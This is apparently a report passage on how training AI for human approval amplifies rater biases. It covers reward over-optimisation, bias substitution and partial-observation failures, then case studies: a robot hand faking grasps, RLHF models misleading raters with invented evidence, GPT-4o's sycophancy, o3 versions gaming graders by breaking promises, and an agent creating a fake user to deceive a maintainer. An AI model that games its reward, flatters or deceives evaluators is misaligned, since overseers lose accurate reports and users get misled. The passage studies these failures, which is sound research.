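The table uses invented numbers for three features. To keep the arithmetic simple, I assume that all answers with a feature share one reward and all answers without it share another, and I treat each feature separately. Training then multiplies the odds of the feature by exactly e^(β × gap). For agreement at β = 1, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e^0.6, or about 0.46, which is a frequency of 31 per cent.

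| Feature | Reward gap | Before training | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 0.4 | 50% | 60% | 77% | 88% |
| Agreement with a false belief | 0.6 | 20% | 31% | 60% | 83% |
| Convincing fabricated evidence | 2 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 29% | 96% |

An optimiser exploits common, mild errors first, but rare, severe ones can dominate later. The weak-pressure rule gives initial rates of 10 percentage points per unit of β for length, 9.6 for agreement and 0.2 for fabricated evidence. Fabricated evidence starts 50 times more slowly than length, despite having five times the reward gap. Its odds grow much faster as β rises, and it overtakes agreement at a β of about 3.9 and length at about 4.3.

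A check early in training could easily miss this. At β = 1, a developer who read 100 answers would have about an even chance of finding no fabricated evidence.

Limiting how far the model moves from the base policy helps more against rare features than common ones. In this example, a cap of 1 on the divergence would still allow every answer to become long, since that requires a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69. Fabricated evidence could reach about 22 per cent, which is still far too much but well below the 96 per cent at β = 5.

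### Choosing the best of N answers

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating N answers from the base policy and keeping the one with the highest reward. Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's answers whose reward is no higher than that of answer y. If there are no ties, y beats the other N − 1 answers with probability U(y)^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. The method therefore multiplies the probability of y by N · U(y)^(N−1), and

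change in frequency = N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

When an optimiser picks the highest-reward answer out of N, only the ranking of the answers matters. Suppose a fraction p of answers contain fabricated evidence, and all of them outrank every answer without it. The chosen answer would then contain fabricated evidence with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a thousand, that is 1.6 per cent with 16 answers and 63 per cent with 1,000, whether the reward gap is 2 or 200.

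Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the best of N replies made agreement more common as N grew, and on the rest it made agreement less common. This result is partly arithmetic, because the selection used the same kind of scores as the measured gap. But the replies used to measure the gap came from a different model, so the gap at least carried over from one model's answers to another's.

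### Ranking the cues that sway people

Training can exploit only cues that an answer can contain, such as length, a confident tone or a mention of a Nobel laureate. The table ranks cues of this kind and leaves out others, such as the colour of a wine or the brand on a loudspeaker. The evidence on the rule's two factors, reward gap and frequency, comes from different sets of answers, so the whole order in the last column is inferred.

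| Feature of the answer | Do people reward it? | How common is it before training? | Expected order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | Measured in people's choices | Half of answers are longer than the median, by definition | Early |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | Measured in experiments | Measured only in finished models, where it is common | Early, where the user is wrong |
| No hedging | Measured in people's choices, but hedged answers may have been worse | Inferred to be common | Early |
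| Headings and bullet points | Inferred | Inferred to be common | Early, if people reward them |
| Irrelevant technical detail | Measured for explanations and abstracts, not chatbot answers | Inferred to be uncommon outside technical subjects | Later |
| Fabricated evidence or authority | Inferred from reviewers' response to a famous name and the errors they miss | Inferred to be rare | Last, but potentially dominant |

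Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis in which an AI annotator followed the principle of preferring the longer answer. Its choices matched 57.1 per cent of people's choices in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of chatbot answers, and 57.7 per cent of those in PRISM. If the answers differed only in length, this would imply a reward gap of about 0.3 and an initial rate of about 7.5 percentage points per unit of β. Some of that gap must reflect the usefulness of longer answers, so bias accounts for only part of it.

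Agreement with a mistaken user has a rate similar to that for length. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the sycophantic chatbot had a 59 per cent chance of getting a higher rating, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.36. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and an AI judge labelled 38.7 per cent of the replies as endorsing the poster. Together these figures give a rate of about 8.6 points. That is too close to the estimate for length to tell which error an optimiser would find first, especially as the eight models' training may already have made them more agreeable. On factual questions agreement may spread more slowly or decline, since the public reward models scored the correction higher on most of Shapira's prompts.

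The effect of irrelevant technical detail on ratings should depend heavily on who the raters are. A needless sentence about the brain appealed to non-experts but put neuroscientists off. If a reward model is trained on specialists' choices in their own subjects, an optimiser might therefore be unable to raise its score by adding such detail.

These estimates are based on what people prefer, but training optimises for the reward model's scores, and the reward model can exaggerate people's biases or add its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that such features were unevenly spread between chosen and rejected answers in the training data of widely used reward models. Across the biases it examined, the reward model's preference differed from the human majority's in 39.4 per cent of evaluations.

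Lamparth and colleagues also describe an audit of a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, that compared answers with rewritten versions of the same length. The model gave higher scores to versions with invented supporting details or a made-up quotation from a named official, while an AI judge marked both down. This suggests that fabricated evidence can raise an answer's score, at least from a reward model. The model also rewarded triple spaces between words, which human raters are unlikely to have wanted.

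Some direct evidence suggests that an optimiser finds raters' preference for longer answers early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

### When the order changes

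In real data, rewards vary among answers with the same feature, and strong pressure favours the answers with the highest rewards, even if the feature has a lower average. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which this reduces sycophancy. Suppose every answer that agrees with a false belief has a reward of 1, while 99 per cent of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 1 per cent, which are brilliant, have a reward of 5. Agreement has the higher average, so weak pressure makes it more common. Once the strength of the pressure, β, passes about 1.05, the brilliant corrections make agreement rarer than it was before training. A few exceptionally persuasive sycophantic answers could instead make agreement more common under strong pressure.

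Even if raters usually prefer agreement, weak optimisation can reduce it. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat a typical correction 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but its average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of corrections, because the reward model gives the tenth answer a very low score to account for how rarely it wins. The weak-pressure rule therefore predicts less agreement. This holds only up to a β of about 0.1, after which the nine better answers outweigh the tenth and agreement increases.

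The formula allows for every answer the base policy could give, but a training algorithm learns only from those the model actually generates. If one answer in a thousand contains fabricated evidence, a run that samples 1,000 answers has a 37 per cent chance of never producing any. Longer runs and more varied sampling make such an answer more likely to appear. Each update during reinforcement learning also changes the policy that the next update builds on. A model that first learns to cite more sources may then invent sources more often than the base policy did, which would let the optimiser find a rare error sooner.

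### Too much pressure

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of what happens as optimisation pressure grows. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels to imitate it. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, an effect called over-optimisation.

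With d for the square root of the divergence from the base policy, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, the gold score followed

- d(a − b · d) when choosing the best of N answers
- d(a − b · log d) under reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for N up to 60,000. More comparisons and larger reward models gave better gold scores. Penalising divergence from the base policy did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that policy. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping sooner, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

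Random error alone can't explain the fall. If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the real share of any gain in reward is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and rater error have equal variances, half of each gain in reward is real improvement and half is error. Real quality still rises, but more slowly than the reward. It can fall only if the errors have a different distribution or are related to quality.

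Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add that the attainable improvement also depends on how much preference data there is. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, it grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, allowing the model to move further brings little real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Extra data raises the ceiling slowly. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 11 per cent.

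Both experiments leave out the human raters' own errors, which matter most here. They treat the gold reward model's scores as the truth, so they measure how badly a smaller model imitates those scores. If human raters prefer padded answers, that preference is part of the standard being imitated, and a developer who used those raters to monitor progress might see no fall in quality.

### Heavy tails

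The order changes most when rewards have a heavy tail, with a few answers earning enormous rewards. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a large value falls more slowly than any exponential. The average of e^(βr) is then infinite for every positive β, so the covariance rule fails however weak the optimisation pressure is.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy and being no more useful. Suppose, for instance, that one answer in a million is worthless but mistakenly receives a reward of 10,000, while the rest average zero. Making that answer a thousand times more common raises the average reward by about 10. The divergence from the base policy is only about 0.006, because 999 answers in a thousand are still normal. In the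 worked example, increasing long answers from 50 to 60 per cent produces a larger divergence, about 0.02, and raises the average reward by only 0.04, so with errors like these an optimiser finds the rare answer first.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of this in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 answers generated by a language model roughly followed a bell curve. A deliberate search for high-scoring text also found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best result for 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. No search can cover every possible text, and both reward models are now old, so newer ones could behave differently.

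Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors have light tails and are independent of quality, relaxing the penalty should keep improving the model. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, most likely because the errors were not independent of quality. Raters' errors will often depend on quality too. For example, fabricated evidence makes an answer worse but, if it is convincing, raises the answer's rating.

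### Removing one bias can feed another

An obvious response is to find a bias and subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement with false beliefs more common. In the worked example, this penalty equals the reward gap, 0.6. The method needs a reliable way to detect such agreement, and they have not yet tested the method in training.

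A successful correction of this kind can still do harm, because features occur together. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "bias substitution" for cases where removing one bias pushes the model to exploit another. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against Skywork-Reward-V2, subtracting λ/100 from the reward for each token (word fragment) in the answer. They repeated the training four times for each of three values of λ.

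| Result after training | No penalty (λ = 0) | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and was wrong more often. Its stated confidence became less useful for predicting which answers were right. Training without the penalty barely changed confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone was not responsible.

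The covariance rule suggests how this could happen. If c measures how confident an answer sounds, weak pressure with the length penalty changes its average by about

β · Cov₀(c, r) − (βλ/100) · Cov₀(c, length)

If confident answers tend to be shorter, perhaps because they leave out hedges, the second covariance is negative and the penalty makes the model's answers more confident. An answer that is 20 tokens shorter gains 1.6 points of reward at λ = 8, even if the reward model's score doesn't depend on confidence. Many reward models give confident answers higher scores, which would add to the effect.

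The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward for sounding confident caused the loss of accuracy, and the penalty may have damaged the answers in some other way. The rise in confidence was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

Replies that endorsed Reddit posters were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for the model and the post, so the penalty might also have been expected to increase sycophancy. In this experiment, it did not significantly change how often the model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, but that is a different kind of sycophancy, and the model was already prone to it.

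Correcting for length also failed to prevent over-optimisation in the experiments without a separate reward model, and may have made it worse.

### Why a fixed test set can't detect it

Developers often test a correction to the reward on a fixed set of answers, measuring whether the reward still correlates with length and still favours the better answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer.

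Their proof uses a reward that is the sum of three features: length, confidence and quality. The correction removes length. In the test collection the three features are uncorrelated, so the correction appears to remove the bias and leave everything else alone. But the effect of training depends on how the features are related in the base policy's own answers. Removing length changes average confidence by −β · Cov₀(length, confidence) and average quality by −β · Cov₀(length, quality). Four base policies can therefore produce four different outcomes:

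| Length and confidence in the base policy | Length and quality in the base policy | Effect of removing length |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Longer answers are worse | Quality rises and confidence stays the same: success |
| Related | Longer answers are worse | Quality rises but confidence also changes |
| Related | Longer answers are better | Quality falls and confidence changes: bias substitution |
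| Unrelated | Longer answers are better | Quality falls and confidence stays the same: overcorrection |

The test collection, the reward and the correction are identical in all four cases, so any score based on them must be identical too.

The proof requires the test answers to differ from those of the base policy. If testers use the base policy's own answers and know β, they can weight each answer by e^(βr) to estimate what training will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the base policy rarely gives. For example, a sample of a few hundred answers may include none with fabricated evidence.

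Lamparth and colleagues found a related problem in a published correction for length. Across five reward models, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled the answers to all prompts. But a developer choosing the best of 64 answers compares answers to the same prompt, and there the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. With one reward model, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent. Correcting a single bias can still work. Another published method, which removes the direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation, improved the chosen answers to general requests for four of the five reward models.

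### Testing the trained model

The remedy is to measure several features on the answers that the model gives after optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this can separate the four outcomes, provided the testers know which features are irrelevant to quality and can measure quality itself. In practice, they recommend that developers

1. optimise the same base policy against the original reward and the corrected one, using either best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning;
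2. compare the quality of the two sets of answers, using a measure independent of the reward;
3. compare at least their length, confidence and sycophancy, whichever of these the correction targeted;
4. report how much the correction changed the scale of the rewards, since this alters the effective pressure; and
5. repeat the test with a base policy from a different family of models.

None of the 30 published corrections surveyed came with enough evidence to pass. Five reduced true quality in at least one setting, either in the original work or in the new tests. Another twelve improved an optimised model's answers, but their developers did not report what happened to the other irrelevant features, so nobody can tell whether the improvement came with a new bias.

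The test compares averages, and it can detect substitution only among the features it measures. In the worked example, fabricated evidence appears in fewer than one answer in a hundred at β = 1, so a team that followed the list but tracked only length, confidence and sycophancy could still miss it. Testing again at higher optimisation pressure would give the team a better chance of seeing it.

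## Training runs and releases that followed human approval

The covariance rule predicts which rater errors training will amplify, but it takes the rewards as given and assumes that training works perfectly. In at least four publicly known cases between 2017 and 2025, researchers and companies optimised AI systems for people's approval and got bad results.

### The robot hand

In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on non-experts' choices between pairs of short video clips (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the system kept showing people the pairs it was least certain about. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

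In another task, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera. It looked as if it was holding the object, and the people comparing the clips approved. OpenAI does not explain in its post how the researchers noticed, but they could check because a simulation records where everything is. They solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

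The people watching the hand saw a flat picture that looked right, so they need not have been biased or careless to approve it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happens, known as partial observation.

Let s be everything that happens during a task, O(s) the part that the rater sees, and G(s) the true value of the outcome. The rater has to guess what happened, and gives each possibility s′ a probability B(s′ | O(s)). The outcome then appears to be worth

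G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

where the sum runs over every s′ that the rater considers possible. If raters choose between clips according to the Bradley-Terry formula, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs instead of G. It therefore looks for the policy whose results appear best on average.

Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates a policy's results, counting zero whenever the rater does not overestimate them, and let E⁻ be the average underestimate. Then for any policy

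average apparent value − average true value = E⁺ − E⁻

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, unless the two tie, so the left-hand side is larger for RLHF's choice. That choice must therefore have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, where results look better than they are, and the second overjustification, where the policy does worse work to leave the rater with a less unfavourable impression.

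The hand is a case of deceptive inflation. Suppose an honest attempt at a grasp succeeds 80 per cent of the time and visibly fails otherwise, while hovering in front of the object always looks like a grasp. If a grasp is worth 1 and the rater believes what the picture shows, an honest attempt has an average value of 0.8, both apparent and true. Hovering has an apparent value of 1 and a true value of 0, so training favours hovering.

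Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the time to plan. If the student spends the whole hour explaining, the adviser is better informed, but they have no time to discuss what to do next.

Both failures can occur when an AI assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. Training can teach the assistant to suppress error messages if the user doesn't suspect that silence may hide a failure. If the user too readily suspects that silence means a skipped step, training can instead teach the assistant to produce long logs that the user doesn't want to read. Telling raters to be more suspicious may therefore only replace one failure with the other.

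The proof compares the policy that RLHF selects with the best possible policy, not with the model before training, so a model can improve a great deal during training and still meet the definition of deceptive inflation. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm information about what the rater could not see. This led to the best policy in three of four tests with a simulated rater, though they consider one of those three results luck. The method requires knowing what the rater believes, which is much harder with a real person. In the case of the hand, improving the picture shown to raters was easier than using this method.

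### Wrong answers that raters accepted

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot for raters who could in principle check everything but may not have the time. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, another model wrote Python programs. Several people without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the reading questions, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, 34 on average.

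The researchers trained the reading model in two separate experiments. One used a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on answers to reading questions, and the other used a general reward model based on votes in Chatbot Arena. They did not have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between this substitute reward and a rater's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two raters' verdicts (0.63).

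Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, rated the answers to reading questions. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering rated the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The raters did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

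| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After | Verdicts that were wrong, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment and by 18.3 in programming, while the models became barely more accurate, if at all. In the first reading experiment, raters judging the trained model were less accurate than random guessing.

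Raters tried at least as hard after the model was trained. The reading raters used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. But the average passage was about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which is too long to read properly in three minutes, so the reading raters had to rely on the model's argument and whatever they could find in the text.

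The reading model invented evidence before and after training, but raters found the later inventions more convincing. In one case, it defended a wrong answer with made-up statistics about the economic benefits of making research free to read. It also contradicted itself less often after training. The trained programming model wrote more tangled programs, which raters found hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

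As a control, Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy rose, and the remaining wrong answers misled raters far less often. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward caused the effect in their experiments, but it does not show that the experiments resembled ordinary RLHF.

### Missing text in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the finding that RLHF taught language models to mislead humans. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they explain that they had meant to build on that work but found what they consider major bugs in its code.

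During training on the reading task, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. In most cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. This is consistent with the appendix to the paper by Wen and colleagues, which lists the specialised reward model's inputs as the question, the two options, the chosen answer and the argument.

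Without the passage, the model can't learn to answer from it and the reward model can't identify the right answers, so training can only make the arguments sound more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The missing text may also explain why the model invented evidence so often even before reinforcement learning.

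They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, used a newer language model that could handle text of that length, and had it reason step by step before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward.

In a further run, they left the text out again but kept the other changes. Accuracy was much lower, but unlike with the original code, it did not fall as the reward rose. So the missing text did a lot of damage, but it can't fully explain the original result. The newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must have made a difference too.

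The new runs cast doubt on the finding that reward rises without accuracy, but they involved no human raters, so they don't show whether people would accept more of the wrong answers that remain. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, whose code cut off about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of its result. The programming evidence is therefore less in doubt, although it comes from only ten raters and the increase in their error rates was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

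The critique includes a reply from the original team, who say that popular training software often cuts text and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, even if the largest laboratories can. They deliberately hid the passage from the specialised reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

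The point about rushed raters is only partly convincing. Wen's raters could search the passage for a quotation, but the reward model did not have the passage and could not detect an invented one, so it was a poor imitation of even a hurried person. The experiments are better evidence about an extreme form of partial observation. When the reward model could not check whether an answer was true, the model being trained became more persuasive, and people who had the passage believed its answers more often. It remains unclear how far this happens when the reward model has the relevant text.

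Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They think this is clear in theory and has already happened in products trained on users' reactions, but they distinguish those reactions from paid annotators' ratings.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. An experimental version took second place in Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that Meta had optimised this version for conversation and that it was not the public version.

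After questions from users, the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version tested was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its rules. Meta had partly disclosed the difference in its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, by attributing the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version".

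LMArena then added the version that Meta had released. On 12 April it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025), which warned that the differences between models' scores were often marginal. On the Elo scale that the leaderboard uses, a model with a lead of d points should win

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of its contests. A lead of 35 points therefore means winning about 55 per cent of the time. When many models have similar scores, a modest gain in votes can move one of them up a long way.

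The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental version fell only from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted the ranking for features such as length and formatting. If the adjustment worked, voters seem to have been responding mostly to something else, such as tone or content.

Chatbot Arena has no answer key, so its votes can't show whether the experimental version fooled people or gave them better conversations. Many people may reasonably prefer a chatty model. But a company that chose Maverick because of its rank would have downloaded a different version, which voters liked much less. The episode is good evidence that a developer can tune a model to win votes, but weak evidence that the tuning made the answers worse.

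### The GPT-4o update

Later that month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version praised almost any idea. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it even supported delusions and destructive plans.

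OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users, like the participants in Cheng's experiments, sometimes favour agreement. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

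Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. A simple example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose that the primary signal scores a sycophantic answer 0.4 lower than a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.6 higher. If the thumbs signal has a share w of the total weight, the overall reward gap is

0.6w − 0.4(1 − w) = w − 0.4

Training discourages sycophancy as long as w is below 0.4. If w starts at 0.25 and each of two changes adds 0.1, either change alone raises w to 0.35, and training still discourages sycophancy. Together they raise w to 0.45, and training begins to encourage it. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not said that its changes worked in exactly this way.

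Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, users' choices between answers, and how much people use the product. Much of this is the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded, so the test was badly suited to finding an error in that signal.

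Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. Willison also considered favouring the numbers over the testers the biggest mistake.

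The testers' unease was a useful warning in this case, but one case doesn't show how reliable such warnings are. OpenAI has not said how often testers feel that a model is slightly off when nothing serious is wrong. If they feel this before most launches, the company would need a better way to decide which warnings to act on.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The problem may have been more obvious after release because a single flattering answer might only seem pleasant, but people who compared their conversations could see that the model called everybody's idea brilliant.

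OpenAI has since promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process. It also said it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good.

### How clear the causes are

The causal evidence is strongest for the robot hand, because the researchers changed what people could see and the false grasps stopped being a problem. It is weakest for GPT-4o, where OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its own explanation an early assessment. A better test of the cause would train the same update with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and compare how sycophantic the two versions are.

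These cases also attracted attention because something went wrong. They show that optimising for approval can fail in several ways, but not how often it fails.

None of the failures requires a model to have any information about the people judging it. The hand did not need a concept of a camera. Hovering in the right place scored well, so training made it more common. Under the covariance rule, training can reward a feature only after some answer has contained it, but a model that can work out what its grader wants could exploit a weakness the first time it has the chance.

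### Models that consider the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that reinforcement learning can push models in this direction. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then worked on coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

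| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The two copies of each version differed only in what the documents had taught them, so this is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affected the model's behavior. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 other coding tests, though unevenly.

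These graders were automated, and the results come from one training run of a model that OpenAI had not yet given any safety training. The results do not show that chatbots study the weaknesses of human raters. But a model that has learned to act on what its grader rewards may not need much more training to do the same with a human rater.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and worked on the 2017 experiments, raised this concern in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he warned that RLHF gives models an incentive to score well rather than to help, and that they are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports him as saying that models can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. If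 so, a model may behave well under evaluation but not in ordinary use.

One of Christiano's examples comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code online and then created a fake user to help persuade the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable. The maintainer was an obstacle to the agent's task and did not grade its work, so the example is better evidence that a model will deceive people than that it will game its ratings.

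Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, began the lectures by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. That forecast depends on how quickly AI becomes more capable, and the cases of the misplaced robot hand and the flattering chatbot provide almost no evidence about that.

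According to the summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects that better graders and fixes for the ways models exploit their rewards will help for the next few generations of models. But he does not give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

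## Protocols that control what the rater sees

An audio engineer can hide a loudspeaker behind a screen, and a case manager can hold back a confession until a fingerprint examiner has recorded what the crime-scene print shows. People who vote on chatbot answers already get this kind of blinding. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), votes count towards the rankings only if they are cast before the site reveals the models' names, according to Arena's *FAQ*. But length, layout and a confident tone can't be hidden in this way, because they are part of the answer the voter has to read.

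Developers try to subtract a cue's effect from the ratings afterwards, rewrite the answer to remove the cue, or ask narrower questions that the cue is less likely to influence. They can also hide test items among the real ones to check how reliable their raters are.

### Subtracting the effect of length

Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, giving each model a strength s. In August 2024 the research group that ran it added terms for style, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains:

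P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z's measure how far A's answer exceeds B's in length, headings, bold text and lists, and the γ's are weights estimated from the votes. For length, z is a rescaled version of

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so 20 extra tokens count for much more between two short answers than between two long ones. The corrected leaderboard ranks models by s alone. The fit can separate strength from length because each model's answers vary. If a model wins more often when it happens to write more than its opponent, the fit gives the credit to length.

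Length had a weight of 0.249, about eight times the largest weight of any formatting feature. Suppose model A beats model B 55 per cent of the time, and A's answers are longer by one unit of z. The log-odds of A winning are log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Length contributes 0.25, which leaves s_A − s_B at −0.05, so B ranks higher even though voters preferred A.

Several real models changed places in this way:

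| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

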